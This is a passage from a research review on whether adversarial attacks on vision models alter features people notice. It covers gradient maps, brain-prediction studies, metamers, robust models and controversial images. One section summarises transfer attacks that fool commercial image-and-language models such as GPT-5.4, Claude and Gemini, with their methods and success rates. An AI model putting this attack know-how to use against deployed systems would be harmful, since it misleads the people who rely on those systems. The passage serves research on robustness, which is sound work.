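### Gradients that agree less with people

The earlier study by Fel and colleagues avoids several of the survey's problems by using gradient maps. Computing a gradient map doesn't require choosing a search range or a number of attack steps, and the size of the gradient doesn't affect the map's rank correlation with a ClickMe map. The map also shows where an attack would begin, since PGD follows the gradient.

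Fel and colleagues expressed each network's agreement with ClickMe maps as a percentage of the agreement between two groups of people. DenseNet121, a CNN, scored highest, at 38%. The most accurate network they tested, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy, scored 22%. BagNet33, a CNN that judges an image from small pieces and is only 63% accurate, also scored 22%. Agreement with people therefore rose with accuracy at first and fell only among the more accurate networks.

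Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern with Clicktionary maps and in their animal-recognition test with partly hidden images, where the most human-like network was BagNet33. The three comparisons use different measurements but the same networks and the same kind of photograph. They describe their trade-offs mainly by drawing Pareto fronts, which slope downwards whether or not there is a trade-off.

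The gradient study and the attack survey come from largely the same research group and use the same ClickMe maps. They support each other as two ways of measuring similar networks, but the survey is not an independent replication of the gradient study. No other group appears to have repeated the survey.

### Predicting the activity of neurons

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, the same group (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) also asked whether more accurate networks are better models of a monkey's visual system. They used recordings from two monkeys, taken from neurons in parts of the inferior temporal cortex that respond strongly to faces. Each monkey saw 14 pictures many times, in a different position each time, so the recordings showed which parts of a picture excited the neurons.

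The researchers fitted the internal activity of 135 networks to the recordings and tested how well each network predicted the response to a picture left out of the fitting. In both monkeys, the more accurate networks tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. Networks trained to resist attack did no better than the rest. In some highly accurate networks, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background.

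This experiment used only 28 pictures and neurons chosen for their response to faces, so it provides little evidence about object recognition in general. But the group found the same decline in three other sets of recordings on Brain-Score, a website that ranks models by how well they predict brain activity.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) updated these comparisons with hundreds of networks in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. For each of three measures, they identified a network at which the measure's relationship with accuracy changes from positive to negative.

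| Measure | Network at the turning point |
|---|---|
| Predicting neurons, Brain-Score recordings | A recurrent CNN with about 70% ImageNet accuracy |
| Predicting neurons, recordings for each part of a picture | TResNet, a CNN designed to run quickly |
| Matching ClickMe maps | An adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 |

EVA-02, a 2023 transformer, labelled ImageNet photographs more accurately than people did. On the second measure, however, it was no closer to the monkeys' neurons than MobileNetV3, a small CNN from 2019. Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that accurate networks have learned to rely on background textures, overall image statistics and written labels in photographs much more than people do.

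Part of the decline follows from the choice of turning point. On the ClickMe measure, the network at the turning point had the highest alignment, so every more accurate network had to score lower. For the Brain-Score recordings, the trend lines run through the Pareto front, so they also slope downward. A better test would measure the correlation among all networks above an accuracy fixed in advance.

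Their own analysis of network design also casts some doubt on the idea that scale makes networks less like the brain. Among the less accurate networks, those trained on more data predicted neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, no design choice they examined explained the differences in prediction. These included the number of parameters, the number of layers, the variety of training data and whether the network was a CNN or a transformer. If networks became steadily less like the brain as they grew, size should still predict alignment within this group.

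### Levelling off or getting worse

Later research with more carefully matched networks suggests that similarity to the brain may level off rather than fall. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. Most of the networks came from a set that varied size and training data systematically. Similarity rose quickly at first and then approached a limit. Much larger models, including CLIP and the DINO family of transformers, ended up near that limit.

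Gokce and colleagues found that a network's accuracy correlated positively with its similarity to brain recordings in all 84 brain regions or sensor groups they examined. In the inferior temporal cortex, the correlation was 0.83 for networks trained on ImageNet. Linsley, Feng and Serre used one of the same sets of recordings for their Brain-Score comparison.

The conflict is smaller than it seems because the correlation of 0.83 includes some very poor networks, trained on as few as 565 images. Gokce and colleagues also ran an analysis of only the networks with at least 40% accuracy, this time averaging similarity over all eight sets of recordings. For those trained on ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and average similarity was 0.67. But Linsley, Feng and Serre put the turning point for the Brain-Score recordings at about 70% accuracy. The correlation could be positive even if similarity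 fell above 70%, or fell for one of the eight sets, so it doesn't directly test their claim.

Other evidence does show a decline, though on a different task. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) measured how closely transformers match people's judgements of image quality. Larger transformers agreed less with people, as did those that saw each training image more times. Stronger data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images to help it cope with new ones, also lowered agreement. Training choices that often improve accuracy can therefore make a network respond to distortion less like people do.

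Tests of how well a network predicts brain activity or rates image quality do not measure where an attack falls. A network could predict the average response of a brain area well and still have a gradient concentrated in the background. These studies make it less likely that accurate networks are becoming less human-like in every respect, but they do not contradict the survey's narrower finding about attacks.

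### Why people's preference for transformer attacks points the other way

Veerabadran and colleagues had people compare two altered versions of a photograph, one made by attacking a CNN and the other by attacking a transformer. People more often thought that the transformer version looked like the attacker's target. The survey would suggest the opposite, because attacks on CNNs fell closer to the features people had marked than attacks on transformers did.

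Both findings can be true because they concern different objects. The survey compares a perturbation with the features of the object in the original photograph, while the experiment asked people about the object the attacker wanted the model to identify. For example, an attack on a photograph of a dog might strengthen two edges in the leaves behind it until they faintly resemble a cat's ears. People may find the result more cat-like, but the attack will get a low alignment score because the ClickMe map marks the dog's face. The stronger edges in the transformer perturbations fit this explanation.

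The attacks also had different aims. Linsley and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that led to any wrong answer. Veerabadran and colleagues chose the wrong answer in advance and allowed changes of up to 16 brightness steps, which let each attack add more visible structure. A preference found with changes that large may not hold for the smallest successful perturbation.

The experiment compares the two families more fairly than the survey does, because its CNNs and transformers were trained on the same images and were almost equally accurate. But because their accuracy was so similar, the experiment can't show whether attacks become more or less meaningful to people as accuracy rises. To test that, researchers would need to show people attacks on several models from the same family that differ in accuracy.

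## Are current web-trained and image-and-language models attacked through features people notice?

Most studies of where attacks alter images have used ImageNet classifiers. Many vision models in use in 2026 instead learned from billions of web images, and image-and-language models such as GPT-5.4 answer questions about pictures. Evidence about attacks on these models is mostly indirect. Some attacks that transfer to commercial models contain outlines of the object the attacker wants the model to report, but these are clear only after researchers amplify the perturbation. The studies of these attacks do not report asking people what the attacked pictures showed.

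### More data and larger models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The models included ordinary classifiers, CLIP and the similar SigLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The tests used random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image, added objects, corruptions such as blur, and artistic versions of the ImageNet classes. The researchers estimated each model's attack success rate, which is the percentage of images it had classified correctly but got wrong after the change.

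When they considered only the amount of training data, a tenfold increase went with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in this rate. But larger models usually train on more data, so the researchers also fitted both factors together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

In the second estimate, which includes model size, ten times as much data is associated with a rate only 0.46 points lower, and a model ten times as large with a rate 12.5 points lower. Between the smallest and largest training sets in the study, the predicted fall associated with data is 13.5 points in the first estimate but only 2 points in the second. Neither estimate isolates a cause, because the models also differed in design and data quality. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images. The best SigLIP models had rates close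 to that after training on about 155 times as many images.

Six people also sorted masked photographs into ten classes, with no time limit. They saw 25 photographs at each of four mask strengths and averaged more than 93% correct at every strength. With the strongest mask, the best models got about 87% correct. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers picked a mask that had been especially effective against some of the models.

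These changes are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far, because they were made without following a model's gradient or searching for the smallest change that worked. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. A model could become much better at recognizing images with masks and remain just as easy to fool with a faint perturbation.

Part of the improvement may also come from familiarity, since web-trained models have already seen many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C*. They devised six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, so the human advantage under masks does not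 extend to all distortions.

The models still made different mistakes from people. To compare mistakes, the researchers used error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong, and κ measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of images by chance. Agreement on 80% would give a κ of (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Between people and models, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that the best models use background pixels, which would fit the ImageNet survey's finding that attacks on accurate models fall further from the features people mark.

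### Attacks that transfer to commercial models

Researchers attack commercial models with perturbations made using open models, usually several versions of CLIP. They choose a target picture, such as a market scene, and alter another photograph until the open models represent the two similarly. They then ask the commercial model to describe the altered photograph and the target, and count the attack as a success if a language model judges the two descriptions similar enough.

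*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) proposes that many earlier attacks of this kind failed because their perturbations were spread evenly over the picture and had no clear meaning. Successful perturbations contained details of the target, so the researchers designed M-Attack to add such details. With changes limited to 16 brightness steps, it succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but only 29% to 37% on Claude models.

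Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, found that M-Attack succeeded 36.2% of the time on average against ten newer commercial models, and 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4. Newer models may be harder to fool with this attack, although differences in scoring between the two papers could account for some of the drop. The newer models were still not robust, since a stronger attack made with the same three CLIP models succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. According to the paper's references, the Claude model was Sonnet and the Gemini model was the small Flash-Lite version.

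The attack also made models worse at recognizing what the original photograph showed. Six commercial models averaged 60.7% accuracy when answering questions about ordinary photographs, but 16.1% on attacked versions.

The attacks' success depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. The table gives Nie and colleagues' averages for six commercial models. The middle column shows how much each pixel value would change if the same L2 norm were spread evenly over all of them.

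| Limit, in brightness steps | Equivalent change to every value, in steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.3 | 47.7% |
| 12 | 8.8 | 67.3% |
| 16 | 10.9 | 81.4% |

These perturbations are several times larger than the smallest ones that fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, perturbations made with a robust model began to change what people reported seeing at about 6 steps. The perturbations here are therefore large enough to affect people if they have the right structure, but their size alone doesn't show that they have it.

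*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) aimed to make models give incoherent or false answers rather than a chosen one. The attack failed on commercial models when it used much smaller perturbations, limited to about 2.5 steps, which the researchers considered invisible. A conspicuous patch of noise did work, and the models confidently described objects that weren't there or switched language unprompted. Noise without recognisable content can evidently cause errors if the attacker doesn't mind people noticing it. Target details may matter more when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and has to keep the change small.

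### Whether people can see the target

Nie and colleagues show amplified perturbations for three pairs of pictures. They say their own perturbations have cleaner, more coherent outlines of the target, while those from M-Attack and similar methods are fragmented or dominated by irregular fine patterns. The 2025 M-Attack paper, however, credited that method's success to the target details in its perturbations. The two descriptions are compatible, because the 2025 paper compares M-Attack with weaker attacks and Nie and colleagues compare it with a stronger one. But both groups were judging pictures that illustrated the merits of their own method, and three pairs are too few to establish how often the outlines appear.

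The outlines are also weak evidence about the commercial models themselves, because the attacker moves the image towards a target picture, using several models and random crops. Fort and Whitaker showed that a suitable method can produce coherent pictures from ordinary CLIP models. Measurements of CLIP's perceptual manifolds showed that these models also accept images that look like noise.

Transfer shows that the models share some features. Even perturbations that Nie and colleagues made with a single CLIP model succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 81.4% for those made with three. The shared features might include the target's visible outlines, faint patterns that people don't recognise, or both. Researchers could test this by removing the outlines from a perturbation, keeping its size the same, and checking whether it still transfers.

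Giving a model more time to reason does not reliably help it recover the original object. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with a high level of reasoning. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the perturbations had no clear effect on people who answered slowly. The comparison is loose because a model that writes out more reasoning may not get more information from the picture.

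*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) confines its perturbation to regions that matter for a picture's meaning, and it beat earlier attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. This suggests that changing the main content of a picture is an effective way to mislead these models. It doesn't show that the models are most sensitive there, because the attacker chose the location instead of using the gradient to find it. The researchers assessed visibility with image-quality measures and did not test it with human observers.

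The closest test with people is in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduced a successor to M-Attack. Participants labelled each of 50 images, 25 attacked and 25 untouched, as "perturbed" or "clean". They identified 42% of the attacked images at a limit of 16 steps and 27.4% at 8 steps. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of untouched images that people called perturbed. If that share were also 42%, people would have done no better at 16 steps than by guessing.

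In a second test, ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. The researchers told them that half the images were untouched, although all 40 had been attacked. People picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack and about 30% of those from M-Attack and its successor. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the 30% shows only that M-Attack's changes are less conspicuous than the others. Perturbations with more target detail may blend into a photograph better than noise does.

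Neither test included a question about what the pictures showed, so the results don't show whether the target influenced people. Veerabadran and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons could settle this, and their largest perturbations had the same 16-step limit as these attacks.

### A clinician's reading of attacked X-rays

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) examines what attacked images show, though its targets are three CNNs used as medical classifiers. The attack rebuilds each X-ray with a diffusion model, adjusting the text input that guides the model, rather than the pixels directly, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The resulting images look like plausible X-rays, but the method does not search for the smallest perturbation.

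They measured the damage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the attack reduced one network's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.39, so the network tended to score X-rays without atelectasis higher than X-rays with it. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the attacked images in this test, but for only 73.8% when the networks had to identify many diseases at once.

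The atelectasis result suggests that the attack mostly changed features that affect the network's answers but not a clinician's. The lower figure could mean that the attack altered visible signs of disease in about a quarter of those images, in which case some of the networks' new answers may have been reasonable. It could also mean that the clinician was less consistent when there were more diseases to consider. A second reading of the original X-rays, or a reading of X-rays that the diffusion model had rebuilt without an attack, would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports neither. The readings also appear to come from one person, and Pal and colleagues call for a test with several radiologists.

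### Missing measurements on current models

The studies of commercial models do not report perturbation tolerance, adversarial alignment or what people see in the attacked images, so they do not show whether the trends in the ImageNet survey continue in these models.

Researchers outside the companies would have difficulty measuring perturbation tolerance. They could shrink a transferred perturbation until the model's answer changed back, but a perturbation made for that model might work at a far smaller size. They would also need a rule for when an answer has changed, since a model may describe the same picture in different words each time. To measure adversarial alignment, they could compare a transferred perturbation with a ClickMe map, but the perturbation's location depends on the open models used to make it. For models with public weights, such as CLIP and DINOv3, researchers could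 calculate both quantities directly.

### Features that people find hard to interpret

Research on what these open models respond to gives some idea of what an attack might change. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared six vision transformers. They used sparse autoencoders to break each network's internal activity into many features, each intended to represent one thing. They then selected features that mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs.

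For each feature, participants saw pictures that activated it strongly, with the active regions highlighted. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture, and others described it in words. The analysis covers 377 people. In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level, and the last column measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Model | Location score | Agreement between descriptions |
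|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, base size | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| Ordinary classifier, small | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The last four models are about the same size as the first but were trained on much broader data, and people found their features harder to locate and describe. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they scored lowest on them. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to support this firmly. The correlation between the location score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which could be chance or a real decline in the score as accuracy rises.

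Features confined to a small part of the picture were easier to interpret. But features were not clearly easier to interpret in models whose important regions overlapped more with the regions people attend to (correlation 0.14, again across only six models). This fits Fel and colleagues' caution that a model may select the same region as people but use it differently. Colin and colleagues did not test attacks, however.

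## Do more robust models agree more with people?

On several tests, models trained to resist attack agree with people more than standard models do. Among robust models, though, researchers have found no clear link between robustness and agreement with people. Even the best robust models misclassify many artificial images that people label confidently and consistently.

### Images that a model treats as equivalent

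Two different mixtures of light can look like the same colour because they produce the same responses in the eye. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to neural networks. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same internal activity in a model as a particular photograph, even if the two look nothing alike. To make one, the researchers:

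1. pass a photograph through the model and record the activity at a chosen stage;
2. start a second image from random noise and measure how far its activity at that stage is from the photograph's;
3. follow the gradient to change the second image's pixels so that this difference shrinks, and repeat until the two nearly match.

Each stage of these models works only on the output of the stage before, so if a photograph and its metamer match at one stage, they match at every later stage. A model that labels the photograph "dog" will therefore label the metamer "dog" too. If people ignore the same differences between images as the model does, they should also see a dog. A model can pass this test without being much like human vision, since a program that copied every pixel unchanged would pass.

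Participants sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They recognised metamers made from the early stages of ten standard vision models, but did little better than chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. When the experiment began, three of the ten models were among the four best at predicting brain activity. Participants did no better on last-stage metamers from models trained without labels or from models trained to rely less on texture.

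Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision model that Feather and colleagues tried. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not, so the benefit came from the attacks rather than from noise in the training images. Metamers from the late stages of robust models were still harder to recognise than photographs. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave broadly similar results.

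More robust models did not clearly have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample of 25 is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

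Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One reduced the distortion that arises when a network shrinks an image, and the other began with a block of filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The first had much more recognisable metamers, but the second may have been less robust than it seemed. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel excluded seven models with this kind of block from a later comparison because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated such models' robustness.

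Metamers that people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other models too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each model ignores some differences that neither people nor other models ignore, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. If so, an image that produces the same activity as a photograph in several models at once should be easier to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that this holds for groups of CNNs, both standard and robust. Metamers from groups of robust transformers looked natural but were hard to recognise.

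Unrecognisable metamers are examples of the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and others described. Adversarial training does not directly penalise this invariance, so some of it may remain.

### Pushing an image as far as the model allows

A metamer is an image whose activity at one stage of a model matches a photograph's as closely as possible. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) instead looked for images whose activity at one stage differs as much as possible from a photograph's, but which still strongly activate the model's output for the same class. For the class "cup", for example, the search looks for the most unusual image that the model still clearly classifies as a cup.

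The search uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the algorithm keeps the lists that best meet both goals and varies them to make the next batch. The researchers measured the difference from the photograph in the pixels, at a middle stage of the network and at a late stage. Differences in the pixels mostly affected brightness and contrast, those at the middle stage affected texture and colour, and those at the late stage affected viewpoint or the number of objects.

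In a test, 25 people saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose among 12 categories. They recognised images from a robust ResNet-50 better than images from a standard one at all three stages, though the advantage was smaller at later stages. They recognised the robust network's images best when the search had changed the pixels and worst when it had changed the late stage. For the standard network, they recognised the late-stage images best.

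Adversarial training may therefore make a model's tolerance of simple changes more human-like than its tolerance of changes in pose or arrangement. The decline with depth may also depend on the type of training. The human test used a network trained against L2 perturbations. When Tausani and colleagues repeated the search on a network trained against L-infinity perturbations, other robust networks recognised the late-stage images at least as well as the pixel-stage ones, but no people took part in that test.

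The image generator also makes the results look more natural than those of an unrestricted search. The standard network's images lacked the fine speckle that usually appears when researchers maximise such a network's output. Both networks used the same generator, so the generator alone cannot explain why people recognised the robust network's images better. But it could keep the search from finding some of the strangest images that each network accepts.

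### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Robust models and people sometimes make the same mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues discovered this while investigating why accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images had stalled in the low seventies. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, and fitted a scaling law to the results. With generated images as good as real ones, the law is

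L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, E corresponds to a limit of about 90% under attack.

According to this law, reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as they used to train their best model. The estimate assumes that training methods stay the same, and it extends the fitted curve far beyond the data. It is therefore better evidence that scale alone is impractical than that 90% is an exact limit.

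To find out why errors might remain, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers classified the attacked images and then the clean versions, and GPT-4 classified the attacked ones. The people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the clean versions. If they had correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average over the whole test set would have been 90.46%.

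Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), the model and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, apparently because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to identify.

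A perfect score on the benchmark would be a fault, because the benchmark always treats the original label as correct. To score 100%, a model would have to call an image a horse even after the attack had made it look like something else to people. Removing the 727 images with unfair labels raises the best model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human average from 90.46% to 96.46%. Unfair labels therefore explain why the ceiling is below 100%, but not the gap between the model and people, which stays at about 17 points.

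The position of the ceiling is uncertain. The three labellers knew the research, and nobody checked whether the attack had also spoiled some of the images that the model got right. The attack was also designed to find the model's mistakes, not people's. An attack on a model that classified images exactly as people do would in effect search for human mistakes and might find more of them, so even that model could score below 90%.

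These images are partial evidence that robust models agree with people. The attack produced about 280 images that misled the model and most people in the same way. But it also produced 1,902 that misled the model even though the original object was still identifiable under a fairly lenient rule.

### Images that split pairs of robust models

Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which robust models disagree, called controversial stimuli, and asked people to judge them. Golan and colleagues had used such stimuli in 2020 with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes, changing pixels directly. People tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with a standard one. When two robust models disagreed, people often could not recognise anything in the image, so their answers were hard to interpret.

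To get more recognisable images, Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. They chose two classifiers and assigned each a different class, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, in order to minimise

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. If both classifiers give their assigned class a probability of 0.9, the total is only 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 4.6, so the search cannot do well by satisfying only one of them. The method does not use the classifiers' gradients, which means that gradient masking cannot affect it.

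The researchers used four robust ImageNet models, two CNNs and two transformers, all trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. The four models form six pairs, and the eight classes form 56 ordered pairs. The study used three images for each combination of model pair and class pair, or 1,008 images in total. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 images, so each image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two assigned classes, with no time limit, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

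| Comparison | Agreement on each person's choices |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models, on images made to target it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four models, on images made to target the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models, average | 67.3% |
| One participant with another | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants, on images targeting each model | 85.0% to 86.8% |

On the images made to target them, the four models agreed with people no more often than guessing would (50%), although people largely agreed with one another. Ambiguous images do not explain the result. When all ten participants chose the same class, the models agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When a participant was certain, the models matched that person's answer 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer among other viewers matched it more than 92% of the time.

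On a finer score that takes confidence into account and ranges from −1 to 1, the two CNNs had weakly positive results of 0.10 and 0.15. The transformers' scores were not clearly different from zero.

### Why chance performance was not inevitable

The two models in a pair always give opposite answers, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. The average over all four models therefore has to be about 50%, whatever people choose. But an individual model could have matched people much more often than that. To confirm this, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one model's preferences, with about as much inconsistency as real people. That model agreed with the simulated participants between 85.5% and 87.9% of the time on the images made to target it.

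The 50% can be a sign that neither model switches labels where people do. Suppose, as a simplified example, that images lie along a line, with cat photographs between 0 and 1 and dog photographs between 9 and 10. People say "cat" below 5 and "dog" above it. Model A switches from "cat" to "dog" at 3, and model B switches at 7, so they disagree about every image between 3 and 7. People agree with B from 3 to 5 and with A from 5 to 7, so if the images are evenly spread, each model matches people on half of these images. If A switched at 5, as people do, it would match them on every image the models disagree about.

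But A and B would also score 50% each if they switched at 4.9 and 5.1, very close to where people do. The chance-level scores show that none of the four models was clearly more human-like than the others. They also show that the search could find hundreds of images that each model confidently got wrong by human standards, but not how common such images are.

That is why it matters how models do on images that were not made to target them. In the example, a third model that switches at 4 would match people on 75% of the disputed images, and one that switches at 4.5 would match them on 87.5%. A third model's score depends on how far its boundary is from people's, and the design does not fix that score at 50%.

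On this fairer test, the four models did better than chance but worse than people. So did the 17 other models, which Reznik and colleagues took from the most robust on RobustBench and did not use to make any of the images. These 17 scored between 60.7% and 73.2%, and on average they agreed with a participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people, so robust training had not given them a shared way of classifying these images.

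Comparing the two tests suggests that much of the disagreement in the first comes from quirks of the targeted model, as with metamers. People may have quirks of their own, but nobody can run the same search on an individual person's visual system, so the first test exposes the models to an attack that the participants never face. The test with the 17 other models avoids this problem, but it still uses images chosen because two robust models disagreed about them, so the 67.3% figure does not indicate how often robust models agree with people about ordinary photographs.

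More robust models did not agree more with people. The 17 models' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%. Reznik and colleagues calculated how two measures of agreement correlated with model size, clean accuracy and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The models rank in almost exactly the same order under PGD as under AutoAttack. None of the six correlations, which ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, was statistically significant. The ResNet-101 was the least robust of the four models used to make the images, but on images not made to target it, it agreed with people more often than either transformer did.

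With only 17 models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance even in a single test, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It also included no standard models, so it cannot show whether adversarial training improved agreement. Golan and colleagues' earlier results with simpler images suggest that it does.

### Brain and behaviour scores

Hoak and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether models that are more like people or animals are harder to attack. They took 144 ImageNet models from Brain-Score, which tests models against behaviour and brain activity, and on engineering performance such as accuracy on blurred images. They compared each model's scores on 105 of these benchmarks with its accuracy under AutoAttack at three small L-infinity limits. The largest was 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet. They used small limits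 because most standard models would score close to zero at the usual one.

Models' average scores for similarity to brains or human behaviour, taken across many benchmarks, predicted robustness poorly. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average score explains.

| Average score | Limit of 0.25/255 | Limit of 0.5/255 | Limit of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
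| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering performance | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The figures for the smallest limit may partly reflect ordinary accuracy, because mistakes on clean photographs make up a larger share of all mistakes when the attack is weak.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the largest limit, the best predictor among the brain benchmarks was how well a model matched the responses of neurons in V2, an early visual area, to natural textures. Among the engineering benchmarks, the best were tests with pictures whose shape and texture conflict. Models that followed the shape, as people usually do, tended to be more robust. Many behavioural benchmarks and several benchmarks based on fMRI correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger limits.

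Hoak and colleagues call the best benchmarks strong predictors, but the scale on their chart of correlations runs from −0.4 to 0.4. A rank correlation of 0.4 would explain only about 16% of the variation in the models' ranks, though that is well above the averages at the same limit.

The robust models also had very similar benchmark scores. Hoak and colleagues take this as evidence that a particular kind of similarity to biological vision makes models robust, and suggest training models to do well on the texture and shape benchmarks. But their collection included adversarially trained models, and adversarial training might produce both the robustness and the similar scores. In that case, teaching a standard model to prefer shape might not make it much more robust. Testing the correlations separately among standard and adversarially trained models would help tell these explanations apart,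 since the metamer study's overall correlation came mainly from the difference between those two groups.

The metamer study supports the view that these measures capture different things. Feather and colleagues compared how recognisable each vision model's metamers were with the model's Brain-Score results for four visual areas, and no correlation remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

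### Near photographs and far from them

The results conflict less when we distinguish a model's stability near photographs from the location of its class boundaries elsewhere. In the example of images along a line, models A and B both keep the correct answer for every photograph under any change smaller than 2, so they are equally robust at that size, but they disagree about all the images between 3 and 7. Training them to withstand changes up to 2 cannot determine where the boundary should be in the wide gap between the cats and the dogs.

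The gap is also wide for real images. A perturbation within the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 has an L2 norm of at most about 6 on a 224-by-224 image, while two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Adversarial training directly constrains a model's answers in a small region around each training photograph and influences them elsewhere only indirectly. Reznik and colleagues likewise do not think their results show that the models failed at what they were trained to do, since the generated images were not restricted to those regions.

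Robust training does have an indirect influence, however. Perturbations from robust models can change what people report seeing at sizes well beyond the training limit, and metamers that start from noise become more recognisable. A plausible reason is that robust models rely on more visible features, which also affect their answers on images far from any photograph. These features only partly overlap with those that people use, and the models may combine them differently.

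How much agreement an experiment finds depends on how the researchers chose the images. A targeted attack on a robust model tends to add features that people also associate with the target class. Other experiments search for images on which two robust models disagree, so that at least one of them departs from human judgement. Both methods can succeed on the same model, so it can appear to match human judgement in one experiment but not in another.

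Most of the benefit seems to come from having robust training at all. Greater robustness brought no clear further gain among the 25 models in the metamer study or the 17 in the study of controversial images. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that raising the training limit helped only up to a point. Reznik and colleagues infer that higher RobustBench scores alone should not be expected to bring models closer to people.

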